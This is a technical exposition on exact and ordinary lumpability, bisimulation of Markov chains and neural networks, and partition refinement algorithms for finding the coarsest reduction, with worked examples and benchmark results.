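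A state's pre-sum from its own class is therefore the total rate coming in from the other states in the class, minus its own exit rate. Unlike ordinary lumpability, exact lumpability has to account for moves within a class, because they may make one state in the class more likely than another.

Romanello and colleagues point out that states in the same class may have different exit rates if the incoming rates from other states in the class offset the difference. For example, let a chain move from a to b at rate 2, from b to c at rate 4, and from c to each of a and b at rate 1. The exit rates of a and b are 2 and 4, but b also receives rate 2 from a. Their pre-sums from {a, b} are 0 − 2 = −2 and 2 − 4 = −2, so the partition {a, b}, {c} is exactly lumpable.

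Some definitions of backward bisimulation are stricter. *Specification, Construction, and Exact Reduction of State Transition System Models* (Bugenhagen and Beard, 2012) requires equal incoming transitions from every class and equal exit transitions. Together these conditions imply exact lumpability, but a and b do not meet them. A separate exit condition makes sense when the incoming sums leave out the negative diagonal, because incoming rates alone don't show how fast a state loses probability. Feret and colleagues leave the negative diagonal out of their rate matrix so that moves between merged states can appear in the quotient as a transition from a state to itself.

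Exact lumpability also helps in finding a chain's long-run equilibrium. If every state of a finite continuous-time chain can reach every other, the chain has a single equilibrium distribution, which it approaches from any start. Dividing the quotient's equilibrium probabilities evenly within each class gives this distribution. In the example, the quotient moves between {a, b} and {c} at rate 2 in both directions, so each class has equilibrium probability 1/2, and states a and b have probability 1/4 each. For larger chains, Takahashi's algorithm computes equilibrium probabilities by working with groups of states. *Lumpability and time reversibility in the aggregation-disaggregation method for large Markov chains* (1989) cites Schweitzer's result that the algorithm converges in one step on an exactly lumpable chain.

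### Partitions that satisfy both conditions

The two dispatcher chains show that neither kind of lumpability implies the other. A partition that has both is called strictly lumpable. Symmetry often produces such partitions. If two machines are identical, swapping them exchanges the states UD and DU and leaves the chain unchanged, so these states have matching pre-sums and post-sums. Bugenhagen and Beard use symmetries to reduce models of biochemical reactions from a high-level description, without first generating the full chain.

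The partition with only one class is always ordinarily lumpable, but it is exactly lumpable only if all columns of the matrix have the same sum. Exact lumpability can therefore separate states even in a chain without labels.

The taxonomy that Romanello and colleagues published in September 2026 also connects the two notions through time reversal. Watching a continuous-time chain backwards in equilibrium gives another Markov chain, whose rate from t to s is

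π(s) q(s, t) / π(t)

where π is the equilibrium distribution. If a partition is exactly lumpable, π is class-constant, so π(s)/π(t) depends only on the classes of s and t. Equal pre-sums in the original chain then become equal post-sums in the reversed one, and the partition is ordinarily lumpable for the reversed chain. The converse can fail because ordinary lumpability does not make the members of a class equally likely. Some chains, including many queueing models, behave the same in both directions. For them, every exactly lumpable partition is also ordinarily lumpable.

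### Reducing a model component by component

Most of the taxonomy concerns models written in PEPA, a language that builds continuous-time chains from components whose activities have types and rates. The taxonomy compares ordinary, exact and strict bisimilarity, each in a strong and a weak version. The weak versions ignore some unobservable activity within a class. Strict bisimilarity implies both ordinary and exact bisimilarity, and each strong version implies its weak one. No other implications hold in general, except those that follow from these.

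Reducing each component before combining them avoids building the full chain. This is safe if replacing a component with an equivalent one always gives an equivalent model. Romanello and colleagues checked this for each way of building a model in PEPA. Hiding makes activities unobservable, a prefix adds an activity before the component starts, and a choice keeps whichever of two components acts first and discards the other.

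| bisimilarity | parallel composition, hiding | prefix | choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong ordinary | yes | yes | yes |
| weak ordinary | yes | yes | no |
| exact and strict, both versions | yes | only without recursion | only without recursion |

Parallel composition, the main cause of state explosion, preserves all six relations. Prefix and choice can break exact and strict bisimilarity because they can add incoming transitions. Suppose one component repeats an activity in a one-state loop and another repeats it at the same rate in a two-state loop. All three states are strictly bisimilar. If a different activity leads into each loop, it enters only one state of the longer loop, so the two states of that loop are no longer equivalent, and neither are the two components.

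Without recursion, which lets a component return to an earlier state, every operator preserves exact bisimilarity, but the relation places few constraints on a component's behaviour. The initial state then has no incoming transitions, so only the total rate of each activity type available in that state has to match. A component that performs activity α and then β is therefore exactly bisimilar to one that performs α at the same rate and then γ.

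## Bisimulation for feedforward networks: merging neurons with equal incoming sums

The number a neuron computes depends only on what comes in: the values in the layer before, the weights on the incoming edges, the bias and the activation function. Prabhakar therefore compares neurons by their incoming weights. If C is a set of neurons in one layer and s′ is a neuron in the next, the pre-sum of s′ from C is the total weight that s′ receives from C,

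PreSum(C, s′) = Σ W(s, s′)

where the sum runs over all neurons s in C. A partition of a network divides each layer into classes separately, so neurons in different layers never share a class. The partition is an NN-bisimulation if any two neurons of the same class, in any layer after the input layer, meet these conditions:

1. They have the same activation function.
2. They have the same bias.
3. They have the same pre-sum from every class in the layer before.

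The quotient network has as many layers as the original and one neuron per class. Each class D takes its activation function and bias from any of its members, and the weight on the edge from C to D is PreSum(C, s′) for any s′ in D. The choice of member doesn't matter because the three conditions ensure that these are the same for every member of D.

### Incoming weights of (1, 3) and (2, 2)

Prabhakar's example is a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no biases. Two neurons in the first hidden layer form a class, and so do two neurons in the second. One neuron in the second class receives weights 1 and 3 from the first class, and the other receives 2 and 2. Both sums are 4, so the quotient has one edge of weight 4 between the two classes.

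Here is a smaller network built around the same four weights:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

e = ReLU(x₂)

c = ReLU(a + 3b − e)

d = ReLU(2a + 2b − e)

y = 2c − d

The neurons a and b receive the same weight from each input, so they can share a class. Then c and d can share one too, because both have pre-sum 4 from {a, b} and −1 from {e}. Writing p for the class {a, b} and q for {c, d}, the quotient is

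p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

e = ReLU(x₂)

q = ReLU(4p − e)

y = q

On the input (0.9, 0.4), the original network has a = b = 0.5 and e = 0.4. The sum for c is 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.4 and the sum for d is 1 + 1 − 0.4, so both neurons have the value 1.6, and y = 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6. The quotient has three hidden neurons instead of five. In it, p = 0.5 and q = 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, so y is again 1.6.

Neurons c and d can be merged only because a and b always have equal values. If a were 0.5 and b were 1, then a + 3b would be 3.5 and 2a + 2b would be 3. Equal sums of incoming weights are enough when all the weights being summed multiply the same value.

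Neurons c and d can merge even though their outgoing weights, 2 and −1, push the output in opposite directions. The quotient adds these weights to get 1. Prabhakar calls it surprising that conditions on incoming weights are enough, given that a network branches in both directions. It is less surprising because one of two exact copies can take over the other's outgoing weights. *DeepAbstract* (2020) shows that this works for any two neurons in a layer that have equal values on every input, whatever their outgoing weights. The hard part is knowing that two neurons always have equal values, which NN-bisimulation can establish from the weights and biases without running the network.

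### Why the quotient computes the same function

The proof has two steps. The first shows that a class-constant assignment, which gives all members of a class the same value, stays class-constant when it passes through a layer. Suppose that v is such an assignment for one layer and that v_C is the common value on class C. A neuron s′ in the next layer then has the value

v′(s′) = A( Σ W(s, s′) v(s) + b(s′) ) = A( Σ PreSum(C, s′) · v_C + b(s′) )

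where the first sum runs over neurons and the second over classes. The second expression follows by grouping the neurons into their classes and taking the common value v_C out of each group. By the definition of NN-bisimulation, A, b(s′) and every pre-sum are the same for all members of the class of s′. So v′ has the same value on all of them.

It remains to show that the quotient computes these common values. Suppose that the quotient's neurons in one layer have the values v_C. A quotient neuron D in the next layer applies its activation function to

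Σ PreSum(C, s′) · v_C + b(s′)

where s′ is any member of D, because the definition of the quotient makes PreSum(C, s′) the weight from C to D and b(s′) the bias of D. This is the same expression as before, so D has the common value of its members.

Repeating the argument layer by layer gives Prabhakar's theorem. On any class-constant input, each output neuron in the original network has the same value as the corresponding output neuron in the quotient. If every input and output neuron is alone in its class, every input is class-constant, so the two networks compute the same function.

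The proof uses only the fact that the activation function gives equal results for equal arguments. The theorem therefore holds for ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh or any other function of a single number, and different classes can use different functions. The weights can have any sign.

Ressi and colleagues credit Prabhakar with showing that preserving a network's behaviour requires looking at incoming weights. The theorem proves only that the conditions on incoming weights are sufficient, but a partial converse holds for a single layer. Suppose the neurons of each class share an invertible activation function A, such as tanh, and the layer maps class-constant assignments to class-constant assignments. If all incoming values are 0, a neuron s′ computes A(b(s′)), so the biases in a class must agree. If the incoming values are 1 on a class C and 0 elsewhere, it computes A(PreSum(C, s′) + b(s′)), so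 the pre-sums must also agree.

The converse fails for ReLU, which is not invertible. Two ReLU neurons with no incoming weights and biases of −1 and −2 both output 0 for every input, but they violate the condition on biases.

### Input neurons have to stay separate

All three conditions concern the layers after the input layer, so the definition allows several input neurons in one class, but the theorem then covers only inputs that give them equal values. In the earlier network, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂ + 1. If x₁ and x₂ form one class, the pre-sums from that class are 1 − 1 = 0 for h₁ and −1 + 1 = 0 for h₂. The two hidden neurons can then merge as well, and the partition is an NN-bisimulation. In its quotient the single hidden neuron always has the value 0, so y is always 1. This matches the original network exactly when x₁ = x₂. On the input (0.9, 0.4), for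 example, the original network gives 1.5.

Merging input neurons is not harmless in general, but it is if their values always agree, as when a system feeds the same sensor reading to a network twice. Ressi and colleagues allow only single-member classes in the input layer, because input neurons have no incoming edges to distinguish them but can still hold different values. They also keep each output neuron in its own class. Merging two output neurons that meet the conditions would lose no information, since their values are always equal, but the quotient would have fewer outputs than the original, and any property that mentions both outputs would need rewriting.

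Prabhakar also discusses leaving inputs and outputs ungrouped, but the paper's minimisation algorithm starts with all inputs in one class and never splits it. As written, the algorithm returns a network with a single input, which matches the original only on inputs whose entries are all equal. Starting with each input in its own class fixes this.

Because each input is in its own class, a pre-sum in the first hidden layer is a single weight. Two neurons in this layer can therefore merge only if they have the same bias, the same activation function and the same weight from every input. Neurons with different incoming weights, such as (1, 3) and (2, 2), can merge only in the second hidden layer or later. In a network with one hidden layer, NN-bisimulation finds only duplicate hidden neurons.

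In deeper networks the reduction also finds duplicates, but some appear only after earlier mergers. In the example, once a and b have been merged into p, c and d both compute ReLU(4p − e), so they become exact copies. One can therefore think of the reduction as removing duplicates from the first hidden layer, then the second, and so on towards the output.

Neurons with equal incoming totals can be merged in stages, because an early merger doesn't prevent later ones from reaching the smallest quotient. Boldi, Velarde and Makse (2026), in *M-Fibration Theory with Applications to Weighted Graphs*, study this condition for weighted graphs in general and prove that a graph and any of its quotients have the same smallest quotient, apart from the names of the nodes.

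### Equal values survive an activation function, but sums do not

The two natural choices for the value of a neuron in a quotient are the common value of the neurons in its class, as in NN-bisimulation, and the sum of their values. *Forward and Backward Bisimulations for Chemical Reaction Networks* (Cardelli, Tribastone and colleagues, 2015) uses both to reduce systems of chemical reactions. Its forward bisimulation gives the total concentration of the species in each class, and its backward bisimulation merges species whose concentrations stay equal if they start equal.

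As with the two kinds of lumpability, the method based on sums works from any starting point, while the method based on equal values requires the members of each class to start equal. *Efficient Local Computation of Differential Bisimulations via Coupling and Up-to Methods* (2021) remarks that in a Markov chain this requirement may not make sense for the system being modelled. A network avoids the problem if each input is in its own class, because a class with one member always meets the requirement.

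For Markov chains, ordinary lumpability tracks sums by requiring equal post-sums. The same condition for a network would allow two neurons to merge if they have the same total outgoing weight to every class in the next layer. The merged neuron's value would have to be the sum of its members' values, so its incoming weights and bias would be the sums of theirs.

The network with h₁ and h₂ shows what goes wrong. Both hidden neurons send weight 1 to y, so their post-sums are equal. The merged neuron receives weight 1 − 1 = 0 from x₁ and −1 + 1 = 0 from x₂. On the input (1, 0), the sum for h₁ is 1 and the sum for h₂ is −1. The original network adds the two values after applying ReLU,

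ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1

while the merged neuron adds first and applies ReLU afterwards:

ReLU(1 − 1) = 0

So y is 2 in the original network and 1 in the reduced one. The reduced network outputs 1 on every input, so a verifier run on it would report that y never exceeds 1, which is false for the original network.

The difficulty arises because ReLU does not commute with addition. Equal inputs give equal outputs, but the sum of two inputs does not determine the sum of their outputs. Ressi and colleagues state that ReLU(z₁ + z₂) equals ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) if and only if z₁ and z₂ do not have opposite signs. In this network z₂ = −z₁, so the signs are opposite unless both sums are 0. If two neurons with equal post-sums were both active throughout an input region, merging them by adding would be correct on that region, though not necessarily outside it.

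Without the nonlinearity, the post-sum version works everywhere. Suppose that every neuron outputs its sum unchanged, and let u_C be the sum of the values on class C. Write q(C, D) for the post-sum to class D that all members of C have in common. Adding up the values on D in the next layer gives

u_D = Σ v(s) · Σ W(s, s′) + Σ b(s′) = Σ q(C, D) · u_C + Σ b(s′)

In the middle expression, s runs over the whole earlier layer and s′ over D. The inner sum of weights is the post-sum of s to D, which is the same for all s in C, so only the class sums u_C matter. The biases can differ, because the quotient adds them up. In the linear version of the small network, h₁ + h₂ = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₁) = 0 on every input, so y is always 1 and the merged neuron gives the correct result.

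Inputs can also be merged safely. If two inputs of a linear network have equal post-sums, the quotient can take their sum as a single input and still give the right output for every pair of values. The inputs need not be class-constant, because that restriction comes from tracking equal values, which this reduction does not do.

It would be too strong to say that sums are useless in nonlinear systems. Argyris, Lluch Lafuente and colleagues (2022), in *Minimization of Dynamical Systems over Monoids*, define a forward bisimulation directly by what it preserves. A partition qualifies if the class sums after a step depend only on the class sums before it. (They also allow other operations in place of addition, such as "or" for variables that are true or false.) Merging h₁ and h₂ passes this test if we treat the whole network as a system that updates all its neurons at once and holds its inputs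 fixed. The output depends only on h₁ + h₂, and

h₁ + h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = |x₁ − x₂|

depends only on the inputs. A correct reduced system therefore exists, with one hidden unit that computes an absolute value. What fails is the attempt to build that unit as an ordinary ReLU neuron by adding weights. A quotient by equal values never has this problem, because each merged neuron uses the same activation function as its members.

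### The same condition as exact lumpability

Ressi and colleagues observe that Prabhakar's notion coincides with exact lumpability. Both have the same core condition, equal pre-sums from every class, though a few details need translating between the two.

We can treat biases as weights by giving each layer an extra neuron that always has the value 1 and is in a class of its own. The bias of s′ is then the weight on the edge from this neuron to s′, so equal biases are a case of equal pre-sums. Boldi and colleagues add such a bias node when they turn a network into a weighted graph. Activation functions act like labels on the states of a chain, because neurons with different activation functions can't share a class. The input corresponds to the chain's starting distribution, and both must be constant on each class.

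The quotients look different at first sight. For an exactly lumpable chain, the transition probability from C to D is the pre-sum multiplied by |D|/|C|, while the quotient network uses the pre-sum itself. The reason is that a state in the quotient chain holds the total probability of its class, whereas a neuron in the quotient network holds the value of one member. If every member of C has the value v_C, the class total is |C| · v_C. Rewriting the network's equation in terms of totals brings in exactly the factor |D|/|C|:

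|D| · v_D = Σ (|D|/|C|) · PreSum(C, s′) · (|C| · v_C)

Here the activation function is linear, the bias is 0 and s′ is any member of D. For ReLU networks, keeping the common values is simpler.

Exact lumpability means that a matrix maps vectors that are constant on each class to vectors of the same kind. Ordinary lumpability means the same for vectors whose entries sum to zero on each class. An activation function acts on each entry separately, so it keeps vectors constant on each class, provided that each class uses a single function. But it does not preserve zero sums. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). The post-sum version fails for the same reason, which is why exact lumpability carries over from chains to nonlinear networks and ordinary lumpability does not.

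Boldi and colleagues allow weights from any set with a suitable addition (formally, a commutative monoid), not just numbers, so their method also covers convolutional networks. A layer of such a network consists of channels, which are grids of values. In the graph, each channel is a node, and each edge is labelled with a kernel, a small matrix that the network slides across the grid. Two channels can merge if, for each class of channels in the previous layer, the kernels from that class to one channel have the same sum as the kernels from that class to the other. The earlier proof still works because convolving one grid with several kernels and adding the results is the same as convolving the grid with the sum of the kernels. The input and output layers stay unchanged, as in an ordinary network.

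### Reachability as a linear network

Prabhakar presents NN-bisimulation as resembling probabilistic bisimulation, with pre-sums in place of post-sums. The two conditions differ only because of the direction of the arrows in a Markov chain. Writing the computation of reachability probabilities as a neural network reverses these arrows and makes the conditions the same.

Meggendorfer (2023), in *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions*, describes the standard iterative method, called value iteration. It starts with the value 0 for every state and then updates all states at once, again and again. Target states get the value 1. Every other state s gets

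x(s) ← Σ P(s, t) x(t)

where the sum runs over all states t. The values rise towards the true probabilities of reaching the target. Reaching a given precision can take exponentially many steps, but in practice the method is often much faster than solving the equations. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, report that all probabilistic model checkers compute reachability probabilities by value iteration.

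Each update is a layer of a linear network, so the network has as many layers after the input as there are updates. Every layer has one neuron per state. The neuron for a non-target state s has bias 0 and a connection of weight P(s, t) from the neuron for each state t in the previous layer. The neuron for a target state has bias 1 and no incoming connections.

In the chain, the transition with probability P(s, t) goes from s to t. In the network, the edge with that weight goes from t to s, because the probability of a future event at s depends on the states that can come next. The pre-sum of neuron s from a class C is therefore

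PreSum(C, s) = Σ P(s, t) = P(s, C)

with t running over C, and this is the post-sum of state s in the chain.

Suppose we use the same partition in every layer. The condition on biases separates target states from all others, as a label would. The condition on pre-sums requires non-target states of the same class to have equal post-sums in the chain. Target states need no further check, because value iteration does not depend on what the chain does after it reaches the target. The partition is thus an NN-bisimulation exactly when it is a probabilistic bisimulation of the chain with target states made absorbing and "target" as the only label.

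Craps gives another example like (1, 3) and (2, 2). With "won" as the target, the neuron for point 4 receives weight 3/4 from itself in the previous layer and 0 from point 10, while the neuron for point 10 receives 0 from point 4 and 3/4 from itself. Both have pre-sum 3/4 from the class {4, 10}, and both receive 1/12 from "won". Their values are equal at every step, starting with 0, 0, 1/12, 7/48 and rising towards the limit 1/3.

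Prabhakar's theorem then implies that value iteration gives the same numbers on the quotient chain as on the original. Input neurons can be merged here because the only input that matters is the vector with 0 for every state, which is constant on each class of any partition.

The same chain also gives a second linear network, which moves probability forward in time. The edge from the neuron for s to the neuron for t has weight P(s, t), because the probability of being in t after a step depends on the chain's previous state. The edges now point the same way as the transitions, so the network's pre-sums are the chain's pre-sums, and equal pre-sums mean exact lumpability.

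Since both networks are linear, we can also merge by equal post-sums and track sums in either of them. That gives four combinations:

| computation | equal pre-sums in the network | equal post-sums in the network |
|---|---|---|
| probabilities of states, forward in time | exact lumpability, gives the probability of each state | ordinary lumpability, gives the total for each class |
| reachability values, backward from the target | ordinary lumpability, gives the value of each state | exact lumpability, gives the sum of the values in each class |

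The bottom right entry explains why an exact quotient gives averages for reachability. Each average is the sum for a class divided by the number of its members.

Only the left-hand column applies to a ReLU network, because ReLU does not preserve sums. The network's edges run from inputs to outputs, so equal values require equal incoming weight. In a Markov chain, reachability values propagate against the transitions, so equal values require equal outgoing probability.

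## Computing the coarsest equivalence, for chains and for networks

Checking a proposed partition is easy, because it only takes comparing sums. Finding the coarsest partition that passes looks harder, since even ten states have 115,975 possible partitions. The standard method, partition refinement, avoids the search. It starts with classes that are as large as the labels allow and splits them only when the sums require it. For a Markov chain, the steps are:

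1. Put two states in the same class if they have the same labels.
2. Look for classes B and C (possibly the same class) such that some members of B have different post-sums to C.
3. Split B into groups with equal post-sums to C, then return to step 2.
4. Stop when no such pair of classes is left.

The class C in step 2 is the splitter.

### Two splits on a six-state chain

Jacobs and Wissmann (2022), in *Fast Coalgebraic Bisimilarity Minimization*, use a five-state chain in which only state 4 has a label. Here is that chain with an extra state 6, which always moves to state 1:

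| from / to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The labels give the classes {1, 2, 3, 5, 6} and {4}. With {4} as the splitter, states 2, 3 and 5 have post-sum 1/2 and states 1 and 6 have post-sum 0, so the large class splits into {2, 3, 5} and {1, 6}. State 1 moves to {2, 3, 5} with probability 1 and state 6 with probability 0, so {1, 6} splits too. The classes are then {1}, {2, 3, 5}, {4} and {6}. States 2, 3 and 5 all have post-sum 1/2 to their own class and 1/2 to {4}, so the method stops.

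States 1 and 6 could not be told apart until {2, 3, 5} became a separate class. In general, a difference in labels spreads backwards through the chain, one transition at a time.

### Why the result is the coarsest partition

Let R be any probabilistic bisimulation. At the start, every R class lies inside a single class of the partition, because R-equivalent states have the same labels. Suppose this still holds just before a split with splitter C. Then C is a union of R classes. Two R-equivalent states have the same post-sum to each of those classes, and therefore to C, so the split keeps them together.

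Splits therefore never separate bisimilar states. When the method stops, its partition is the coarsest probabilistic bisimulation. The order of the splits affects only the running time. The method makes at most n − 1 splits for n states, because each split adds at least one class.

This argument doesn't require the weights to be positive or to sum to 1, so partition refinement works on any weighted graph. If we reverse all the transitions, post-sums become pre-sums, and the same program computes the coarsest exactly lumpable partition.

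### From O(mn) to O(m log n)

Let m be the number of transitions with non-zero probability. The simplest implementation works in rounds, each of which recomputes every post-sum and splits every class that needs splitting. A round takes time roughly proportional to m, and there can be up to n rounds, so the total time is O(mn).

The number of rounds varies a lot in practice. *Distributed Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (Birkmann, Deifel and Milius, 2022) runs this simple method across 32 processes on benchmark models from PRISM. A manufacturing model with 4.5 million states took 7 rounds and 406 seconds. A wireless-network model with 1.4 million states, which also has choices without probabilities, took 314 rounds and 855 seconds. A faster algorithm reduced the wireless model in 105 seconds without distributing the work.

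Faster algorithms save work by subtraction. Suppose C has already served as a splitter, so that all members of each class have the same post-sum to C. Later C itself splits into C₁ and C₂. For every state s,

P(s, C₂) = P(s, C) − P(s, C₁)

so once the members of a class agree on C₁, they also agree on C₂. Only one of the two parts has to serve as a splitter, and the algorithm picks the smaller. Wissmann, Dorsch and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement*, trace this trick to John Hopcroft's 1971 algorithm for finite automata.

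Each time a state reappears in a splitter, the splitter is at most half as large as the last one that contained it. A state can therefore be in a splitter at most log₂ n + 1 times, or about 21 for a million states. Each time, the algorithm examines only the transitions into that state, so it examines O(m log n) transitions in total.

With probabilities, a class may also split into many groups, one for each value of the post-sum, and sorting these values can add another logarithmic factor to the running time. Derisavi, Hermanns and Sanders (2003), in *Optimal state-space lumping in Markov chains*, avoided the extra factor with splay trees, which are search trees that rearrange themselves during use. Valmari and Franceschinis (2010), in *Simple O(m log n) Time Markov Chain Lumping*, showed that ordinary sorting is enough if the algorithm skips most of the states that don't need sorting.

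Suppose that C₁ is the splitter. If a state in the class being split has transitions into C₁ but none into C₂, its post-sum to C₁ equals its post-sum to C. All such states in one class have the same value, so only states with transitions into both parts need sorting. Each time a state has transitions into both parts, its outgoing transitions are divided among one more set than before, so this can happen at most as often as the state has outgoing transitions. The algorithm therefore sorts O(m) items over the whole run. It uses a linear-time vote to find any value held by more than half of the states, so that it can set aside the states that share a value.

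Valmari and Franceschinis also found that the published description of the 2003 algorithm omits a case. The subtraction works only if C has already served as a splitter. Otherwise the members of a class may have different post-sums to C, and every part of C must serve as a splitter later. Programs that follow the 2003 description literally therefore sometimes return a partition that is too coarse. On a laptop, the corrected and simplified algorithm reduced a chain of 2.7 million states and 35 million transitions to 272 states in under 14 minutes.

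### Lower bounds for partition refinement

*Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (Groote, Martens and de Vink, 2023) proves that no partition refinement algorithm can do fundamentally better. The result concerns labelled transition systems, whose transitions carry the names of actions instead of probabilities. A partition refinement algorithm here is one that separates two states only because of a difference visible in the current partition. The proof counts the states that move to new classes, leaving out the largest part of each split class, which stays in place. It constructs systems in which each of two actions leads from every state to exactly one next state. On these systems, every such algorithm has to move on the order of n log n states, where n is the number of states in the system.

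The bound also applies to Markov chains. If we give one action probability 1/3 and the other 2/3, the post-sums of a state determine which class each action leads to, so a refinement algorithm for the chain can make only splits that are also allowed in the original system.

Other kinds of algorithm may be faster. If there is only one action, every state has a single successor and eventually leads into a cycle. A 1985 algorithm by Robert Paige, Robert Tarjan and Robert Bonic solves this case in linear time by reading the repeating sequence of labels around each cycle, then working backwards through the states that lead into it. Groote and colleagues show that with two actions, partition refinement still needs on the order of n log n moves, even if it is given the classes of the corresponding end structures. Parallel partition refinement needs time at least proportional to n in the worst case,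 however many processors are available.

### Does reducing a chain save time?

A reduction is worthwhile if computing the quotient and checking it takes less time than checking the original chain. Earlier studies by Kathi Fisler and Moshe Vardi had found that, in model checking without probabilities, reducing first usually takes longer. Katoen, Kemna and colleagues (2007) repeated the comparison for Markov chains in *Bisimulation minimisation mostly speeds up probabilistic model checking*. They generated chains with PRISM, added partition refinement to the model checker MRMC, and averaged ten runs of each experiment on a desktop with 1 GB of memory.

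They tried two starting partitions. One groups states by all their labels. The other depends on the property. For an unbounded reachability question, it merges all states from which success is certain into one state, merges all states from which success is impossible into another, and puts the rest in one class. Some of the results are:

| model | states | states in quotient | check original | reduce and check |
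|---|---|---|---|---|
| anonymity protocol (Crowds) | 2,464,168 | 221 | 20.6 s | 4.2 s |
| leader election | 196,622 | 10 | 0.165 s | 0.175 s |
| polling server, property-specific | 737,280 | 45 | 32.1 s | 0.58 s |
| mutual exclusion, all labels | 308,800 | 18,501 | 0.84 s | 3.0 s |
| mutual exclusion, property-specific | 308,800 | 2,159 | 0.84 s | 0.51 s |
| file sharing | 1,048,576 | 792 | 22 s | 10.2 s |
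| workstation cluster, long-run property | 2,772 | 1,413 | 0.004 s | 0.14 s |
| Crowds with a limit on messages | 42,318 | 103 | 86 min | 0.16 s |

The size of the quotient does not reliably predict the time saved. The leader election model shrank by a factor of almost 20,000, yet verification became slightly slower because checking the original took so few steps. The starting partition mattered more. When it used all labels, the polling server model did not shrink at all, and reducing the mutual exclusion model took more time than it saved.

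The workstation cluster is the most surprising case, because checking the quotient alone took far longer than checking the original. MRMC solves long-run questions by iteration, which converges more slowly the closer a certain eigenvalue of the iteration matrix is to 1. This eigenvalue was 0.156 for the original chain and 0.993 for the quotient, so the quotient needed about a hundred times as many iterations.

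Reduction helped most where the analysis was slow. The query in the last row of the table concerns both the number of messages and the number of steps, and the algorithm for such queries takes time cubic in the number of states.

The absolute times in this study are out of date, and reduction now takes less time and memory. Jacobs and Wissmann's tool Boa runs on a single core, yet on some benchmarks it is more than 3,000 times as fast as the distributed program by Birkmann and colleagues and uses less than a hundredth of the memory. Both newer studies timed only the reduction, so the 2007 experiments remain the more direct evidence about total time.

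### Spiking networks, where the network is a Markov chain

The methods for chains apply directly to some neural networks. In a spiking neural network, neurons exchange brief pulses called spikes, and whether a neuron fires can be a matter of chance. Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026), in *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks Based on Quotient Abstractions*, present CogSpike, a tool that simulates such networks and translates them into Markov chains for PRISM. Each neuron has a potential p, which changes at every step according to

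p ← max(0, r · p + Σ wᵢ yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if input neuron i has just fired and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is an integer weight between −100 and 100, and r is a leak factor between 0 and 1. A neuron's potential determines its probability of firing, which has up to ten levels, and the potential returns to 0 after the neuron fires. Each state of the chain records every neuron's potential, which quickly leads to state explosion.

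The obvious quotient treats each neuron separately and merges all potentials at the same firing level. This loses the weights of the synapses, the connections between neurons. For example, suppose levels are ten units wide and there is no leak. Potentials 41 and 49 are at the same level, but a spike of weight 5 moves them to 46 and 54, which are at different levels. The two potentials are therefore not bisimilar in general, and no single rule for the merged class is right for both. Zandian Jazi and colleagues point out that a plain quotient like this cannot distinguish a strong excitatory synapse from a weak one, or from an inhibitory one.

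They address this by rounding the weights before building the chain. For a chosen integer W, a weight w becomes w · W/100, rounded to the nearest integer. With W = 3, the weights 100, 67, 33 and −50 become 3, 2, 1 and −2. The firing threshold T becomes T · W/100, rounded up. The potentials are then small integers, and the synapses keep roughly their relative strengths.

Rounding changes the network, so the smaller chain is not a bisimulation quotient of the original. Zandian Jazi and colleagues prove that a rounded neuron makes the same decision as the original if its total input is far enough from the threshold. For a neuron with k inputs and W = 3, the total must be more than 16.7k below the threshold, or at least 16.7k + 33.3 above it. In between, errors occur in both directions:

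- A single input of weight 80 should just reach a threshold of 80, but the rounded values are 2 and 3, so the neuron stays silent.
- Two inputs of weight 50 should not reach a threshold of 120, but the rounded values are 2 + 2 and 4, so the neuron fires.

A larger W narrows the uncertain zone but adds states. Removing the zone would require W to exceed 100k, and the reduction would then save nothing.

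For neurons connected in a line, with threshold 100 and weights of 80, rounding cuts the number of possible states per neuron from 242 to 14, a factor of about 17. For four neurons, this multiplies to about 89,500. The measured saving is much smaller, because that figure counts every combination of potentials and the original network never reaches most of them. The number of states that four neurons in a line can actually reach fell from 6,917 to 88, a factor of 79, or about 3 per neuron. Zandian Jazi and colleagues estimate that this still raises the number of neurons in a line that PRISM can handle from four to eight, with a rest period after each spike included.

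### MinNN: partition refinement for feedforward networks

Prabhakar's algorithm MinNN finds the coarsest NN-bisimulation of a feedforward network using the same method as for Markov chains. It first groups the neurons of each layer by activation function and bias, which take the place of labels. It then repeatedly splits any class whose members differ in their pre-sums over some class in the previous layer. The proof above, with pre-sums in place of post-sums, shows that the result is coarsest. The quotient is therefore the smallest that any NN-bisimulation can give, although a smaller network not obtained by NN-bisimulation may compute the same function.

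The small network built earlier around the weights (1, 3) and (2, 2) from Prabhakar's example shows how the algorithm finds the classes:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

e = ReLU(x₂)

c = ReLU(a + 3b − e)

d = ReLU(2a + 2b − e)

y = 2c − d

Each input starts in its own class. All hidden neurons use ReLU and have no bias, so the other starting classes are {a, b, e}, {c, d} and {y}. The pre-sums from {x₁} are 1 for a and b but 0 for e, so {a, b, e} splits into {a, b} and {e}. The weights from x₂ are −1 for both a and b, so they stay together. Neurons c and d both have pre-sum 4 from {a, b} and −1 from {e}. No further split is necessary, and the quotient is the one given earlier.

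The printed algorithm, as we saw, starts with all input neurons in one class. In this example, the hidden classes come out the same. The pre-sums from {x₁, x₂} are 1 − 1 = 0 for a and b and 0 + 1 = 1 for e. But the quotient now has a single input x:

p = ReLU(0 · x) = 0

e = ReLU(x)

q = ReLU(4p − e) = 0

y = q = 0

Its output is always 0, while the original network gives 1.6 on the input (0.9, 0.4). The two agree whenever x₁ = x₂, because a and b are then 0.

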